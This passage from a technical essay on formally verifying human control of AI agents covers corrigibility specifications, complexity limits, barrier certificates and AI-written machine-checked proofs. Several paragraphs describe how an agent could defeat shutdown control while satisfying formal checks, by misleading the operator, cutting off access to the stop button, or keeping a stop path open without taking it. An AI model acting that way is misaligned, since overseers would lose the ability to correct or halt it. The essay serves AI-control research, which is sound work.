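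In one example, two programs each choose a number x, and the second must produce the same output as the first. The verifier lets the first program run until its x has a final value. It then restricts the second program to states where the two numbers are equal, which is allowed because the second program can choose any number. HyPA proved the specification in a few seconds. Running the first program ahead lets the verifier use some of that program's future behavior, though not always enough. The method also requires the temporal part of the formula to be a safety property, so it doesn't cover E, which contains "eventually", but it would cover a version with a deadline.

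*Automated Software Verification of Hyperliveness* (Beutner, 2024) presents a different method for verifying ∀∃ properties of programs. Its tool, Forex, combines a program logic with calculations of which states a program can reach, and turns the search for witnesses into constraints for a solver.

World models learned from data are usually neither over- nor under-approximations, because they can err in both directions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that such models include a measure of their error, which the system updates as it collects data. A reliable bound on the error would help with both quantifiers. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.3 and the error is at most 0.05, the true probability is at least 0.25, so the event can happen.

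It is difficult to reliably limit the world model's error in situations that the agent has rarely seen. Delgrange describes a warehouse delivery agent that discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its data do not include the forklift traffic there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. Current estimates of the error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space, and neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps changing its behaviour.

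### An obstacle, or a reason to choose cheaper specifications?

The complexity bounds can be seen as an obstacle to verifying human control, because the specifications people care about take too much computation to verify on rich world models. They can also be seen as a reason to verify a sufficient condition for control that requires less computation.

Carey and Everitt give the best argument against accepting a weaker specification. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the agent does at least as well as shutting down even if the human's values and behaviour change, as long as the change does not undermine vigilance. If either condition is weakened, the proof constructs a change of mind after which the human suffers a loss. This holds even for an agent that disobeys only in situations that never normally arise.

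Others see open-ended environments as the obstacle. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no oversight procedure of finite power can certify absolute safety in open-ended environments with no time limit. Checking a fixed number of interaction steps is efficient, and it reveals only whether the agent is safe, so the developer can keep model weights and user logs private. Delgrange argues that methods for building provably correct agents are impractical in open-ended domains because they need explicit finite models and exhaustive searches.

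The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is similarly cautious. This list of research priorities, which more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025, stated that quantitative and formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

None of these arguments depends on quantifier alternation. The size of the world model would be a problem for I as well as E, and the difficulty with vigilance is mainly that nobody can write down the human's utility function.

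Published work also supports using specifications that are easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" safety predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that the agent have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. They also list cases that need neither a complex specification nor a complex world model, such as AI hardware with a remote kill switch or a built-in time limit. Song and colleagues note that guarantees limited to some modules of a system still reduce how much people have to control actively.

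ARIA's programme has since moved towards software. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, so it is weak evidence about complexity, but it favours targets with relatively precise specifications.

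A formula that is easier to verify is a good substitute only if it implies the requirement it replaces. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for a concept such as harm may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. B is such a proxy for the operator's control, because an agent can keep a path to a stop open and never take it. The three conditions that replaced the stronger version of E do imply it, so no agent, however capable, can satisfy them and violate it in the same model.

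The operator's freedom to make a request still depends on the real operator. T and ¬s W r carry over from a conservative model to reality, but this freedom does not, because it is a claim about what can happen. An agent can remove it without violating either formula, by misleading the operator or cutting off access to the button. I helps protect access to the button. To guard against misleading the operator, Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, and interpretability tools that detect lying. They expect some existing methods to be insufficient, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

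## Can AI systems that write proofs get past these bounds?

The proof that three simple conditions imply the stronger version of E takes a few lines and works for models of any size, whereas the general algorithm can need doubly exponential memory. People used to have to find such proofs themselves. AI systems can now do much of this work, so a guaranteed-safe AI project might have them search for proofs and only check the results itself.

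Dalrymple and colleagues argue for having AI write proofs and a separate program check them. Formal guarantees for software have been expensive because they take highly specialised work, which AI could automate. They also argue that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The checking program can be a few hundred lines long, and people would have to understand only that program, even if nobody could follow the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that an AI's mistakes in a proof do no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

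Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how to train such an AI with little risk. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, which would limit its potential to seek power. The projects of 2026 instead used general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude.

### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

In ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann extends the idea to systems with continuous quantities, such as power grids. AI would search for a certificate, such as a barrier function or a Lyapunov function, "while the checker stays small and trusted".

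A barrier function is the continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant. It gives every state a number, which has to meet three conditions:

- It is negative in every initial state.
- It is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever it is zero, it is falling.

A run from an initial state to an unsafe one would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. Suppose a device is x degrees warmer than its surroundings, and x changes at a rate of u − x degrees per minute, where u is the heating. An AI controller can set u anywhere between 0 and 10. The device starts with x at most 10 and becomes unsafe when x reaches 20. The function x − 15 is a barrier, because at x = 15 the temperature falls at a rate of at least 5 degrees per minute. This short calculation proves that the device stays safe whatever the controller does, even though there are infinitely many possible states.

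A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles into a desired state. The function is zero in that state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. A similar certificate can prove T. If an agent has to finish some tasks before it stops, and the number of unfinished tasks falls by at least one at every step after a request, the agent must eventually stop.

When nobody can write such a function by hand, an AI can train a neural network to serve as one. A verifier then looks for states where the conditions fail, and the AI trains on these counterexamples in the next round. Checking may still be slow, because confirming that a ReLU network meets a condition at every point of a region is coNP-complete, and the SAT checks for an inductive invariant are hard in the same way. A solver can output a proof for a simpler checker to verify, and Ammann lists two formats for this, but the proof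 may be far longer than the function.

### How long the shortest proof can be

An AI can find a short proof only if one exists. Suppose that, for some kind of specification, every true instance had a certificate that a program could check in t steps. A computer could then decide whether any instance is true without AI, by trying all possible certificates one at a time and reusing the same memory. The checker can read at most t symbols in t steps, so the computer would need only enough memory for about t symbols. The search could take time exponential in t, but it would always give the right answer.

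The memory bounds for model checking therefore also give lower bounds on the number of steps needed to check a certificate. Checking E on succinct models takes exponential memory in the worst case, so for some models E is true but every certificate takes exponentially many steps to check. For some formulas with two alternations, the number of steps is doubly exponential. These results follow from the space hierarchy theorem and do not depend on whether P equals NP.

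For invariants on succinct models, the conclusion depends on the assumption that NP does not equal PSPACE. The two would be equal if every true invariant had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. Few complexity theorists expect this, but nobody has ruled it out. The best case for AI provers is that NP equals PSPACE and P does not equal NP, because every true invariant would then have a short proof and only finding it could be hard.

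| Question about a succinct model | Complexity | Does every true instance have a short certificate that is quick to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Does I hold for a small number of steps? | coNP-complete | only if NP = coNP |
| Does I, T or U hold without a time limit? | PSPACE-complete | only if NP = PSPACE |
| Can the operator enforce a stop? | EXPTIME-complete | only if NP = EXPTIME |
| Does E hold? | EXPSPACE-complete | no |

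The limits apply to every prover, however able, because they concern which proofs exist. They also apply to every kind of certificate, including those not yet invented. For programs with unbounded counters, the halting problem implies that any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can check leaves some true invariants with no proof of any length.

A checker that can ask questions is more powerful than one that only reads. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time checker that tosses coins and questions a prover can confirm any true statement in PSPACE, with only a tiny chance of being deceived by a dishonest prover. With this method, nobody has to write out an exponentially long proof of I. However, the prover's calculation generally takes exponential time, so the method saves work for the checker but not for the AI. With a single prover, it also cannot go beyond PSPACE, which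 excludes E on succinct models.

### Why a particular model may have a short proof

The theorems guarantee that hard instances exist, but an engineer can learn little from them about whether a particular model is hard to verify. The hard instances in the proofs simulate arbitrary computers with huge memories, and few engineers would deliberately build such a system. A programmer who writes a correct program usually has a reason to think it correct that is short enough to keep in mind, and a formal proof can often follow the same reasoning. In the hardware competition, the certificates were compact for most of the circuits that tools could solve, and many certificates were based on small inductive invariants.

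Designers can also choose systems that are easy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing a neural network, or its most important parts, with conventional software that an AI writes or extracts from the network. They also suggest splitting the proof by component. Each component gets a contract that describes what it may assume about the others and what it must do in return, and the verifier checks them one at a time. If the AI finds no proof for a design, the developers can try another, whereas a general-purpose verifier must handle every model it receives.

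This reasoning is weaker for neural networks, because nobody designed their weights to have an explanation. Ammann accepts that a closed-form proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may be intractable, so the plan relies on learned certificates. Whether large networks have short certificates for useful specifications is an empirical question, and the networks in the robustness experiments described earlier had at most a few thousand neurons.

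### Proofs about 123 software libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest test so far of AI-written verification proofs. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof assistant, or language for writing proofs so explicit that a small program called the kernel can check every step.

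The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, so Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a claim about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the main conditions:

| Aspect | What the proofs cover |
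|---|---|
| Property | the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion |
| Code | 239 entry points in the 123 libraries |
| Inputs | every input smaller than 64 megabytes |
| Machine | a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed memory budget |

The work took a few weeks. Claude sometimes had to fix the code first because the libraries contained bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

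An input of 64 megabytes has more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits, far too many for any program to go through. The proofs are much shorter than that. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives a total of 180 million lines, and *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. If the length had doubled with each bit of input, starting from a single line, 180 million lines would have been enough for only 27 bits. For this software, the length of a proof seems to depend much more on the size of the code than on the number of states.

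All these specifications are trace properties. The absence of crashes, memory errors and failed assertions is an invariant, and if "exits normally" also means the program must finish, that part is a liveness property. The same approach could cover comparisons like U with a test program that runs the code twice with different secrets and asserts that the public outputs agree, which is self-composition by hand. It could not cover E, because a test's assertions can only refer to runs that the test carries out, and E requires a partner among all possible runs.

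Anthropic is also publishing the specifications that Claude could not prove. A failed attempt is hard to interpret because the specification may be false, it may be true but have no proof of manageable length, or the AI may have missed a short proof. With enough memory, a complete model checker would eventually determine whether the specification holds on a finite model.

### Other AI-written proofs and their gaps

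Several smaller projects extend the range of systems and properties. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) announced a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on an x86 processor, which is much more complicated than a RISC-V one. Experts guided the AI models. The proof is about the finished machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

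*libshrincs* (2026) comes closer to hyperproperties. It implements WOTS+C, a one-time digital signature scheme, in C, with proofs that the code follows its specification and that the scheme is secure. SHRINCS, a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, uses WOTS+C. Language models wrote most of the proofs under human guidance. The security proof uses SSProve, a framework for comparing an attacker's chance of success against two versions of a program. Such proofs relate probabilities in different sets of runs, as relational properties of MDPs do.

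Proof checkers can process very long mathematical proofs. Anthropic describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with about 13 million lines in Lean, another proof assistant. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accepted it before anyone had read it. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated such proofs. On their scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, a formal proof reaches level 9, which they consider sufficient, and level 10 if people can also read and understand it.

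At level 9, however, people still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The checker worked correctly in each case, since it only confirms that a proof fits its statement.

The gap can also lie between the model and the real system. For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. The agents wrote 613,318 lines, and 4,071 functions passed a review by a second agent. The work led to 418 bug reports. But only tests, with tens of thousands of inputs, link each copy to the original C code, so the theorems could be false of Python if the tests missed a difference. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes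 how fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that runs underneath the program and that the proof did not cover.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but ARIA makes the same prediction in its thesis and funds research on helping people review these parts. An AI could therefore make T or E much easier to prove without making either formula a better description of human control.

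### Proving that a partner exists

Proof assistants can easily express a "for all" followed by a "there exists", since such statements are common in ordinary mathematics. Proof systems designed for programs make the proofs easier to write. Most of these systems build on Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Its basic statement, {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P holds before command C runs, Q holds when C finishes. A proof combines such statements about single commands into one about the whole program.

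P and Q normally describe a single state. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) lets them describe a set of states instead. P is then a condition on the set of states in which the program may start, and Q on the set of all states in which it may finish. Since Q can contain any combination of "for all" and "there exists", the same logic can prove that there are no bad runs and that good ones exist.

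One of their examples is a program that adds a random integer y to a secret h and publishes the sum l. Two runs can have different public results, so the program violates observational determinism. But it satisfies generalized noninterference, which requires that the secret of any run be compatible with the public result of any other. The proof takes one run with secret h₁ and another with result l₂, and constructs a third with secret h₁ and y = l₂ − h₁, whose result is l₂.

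The main idea in the proof is the formula for y. Once a prover supplies it, the formula eliminates "there exists", and the checker only has to confirm an equation for all values of h₁ and l₂. An automata-based tool could not be applied to this program, because integers have no upper limit. If all three variables had 64 bits, there would be up to 2^192 settings to consider, but the proof would stay the same apart from the rules for overflow.

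If y can only lie between 0 and 9, the program leaks. A run with secret 100 has a result of at least 100, which no run with secret 0 can match. Proving such a violation means showing that there are two runs for which no third run fits. The table, based on the comparison by Dardinier and Müller, shows which earlier logics could prove each kind of claim.

| Claim | Quantifiers | Earlier logics that could prove it |
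|---|---|---|
| A program never gives a wrong result | ∀ | Hoare logic and many others |
| Equal public inputs give equal public outputs | ∀∀ | relational Hoare logic and others |
| Generalized noninterference holds | ∀∀∃ | RHLE |
| Generalized noninterference fails | ∃∃∀ | none |

BiKAT, another earlier system, can prove ∀∃ claims about two programs with an "alignment witness", a collection of paired runs that includes every run of the first program and only genuine runs of the second. If every pair satisfies the claimed relation, every run of the first program has a matching run in the second. Using a larger model for π and a smaller one for π' works for the same reason.

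Dardinier and Müller proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their logic is sound and complete, so it can derive every valid statement of its kind and no invalid ones. This is consistent with the bounds on certificates, because completeness does not limit the length of a proof. Some proof steps also require showing that one condition on sets of states implies another, which can be as hard as any problem in mathematics.

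The logic covers only runs that finish, so it does not apply directly to an agent that runs forever. A prover could use it for a version of E with a fixed number of steps, or state E itself in Lean or Rocq with quantifiers over infinite traces. Either way, the main task is to find a rule that produces the partner, as with strategies and prophecy variables.

The argument for the three conditions contains such a rule for the stronger version of E. The rule depends on whether π ever contains a request, and a strategy that builds the partner step by step must choose steps before this is settled. A written proof can refer to the whole of π, so it needs no prophecy variable. The rule is also the same whether there are six variables or a hundred.
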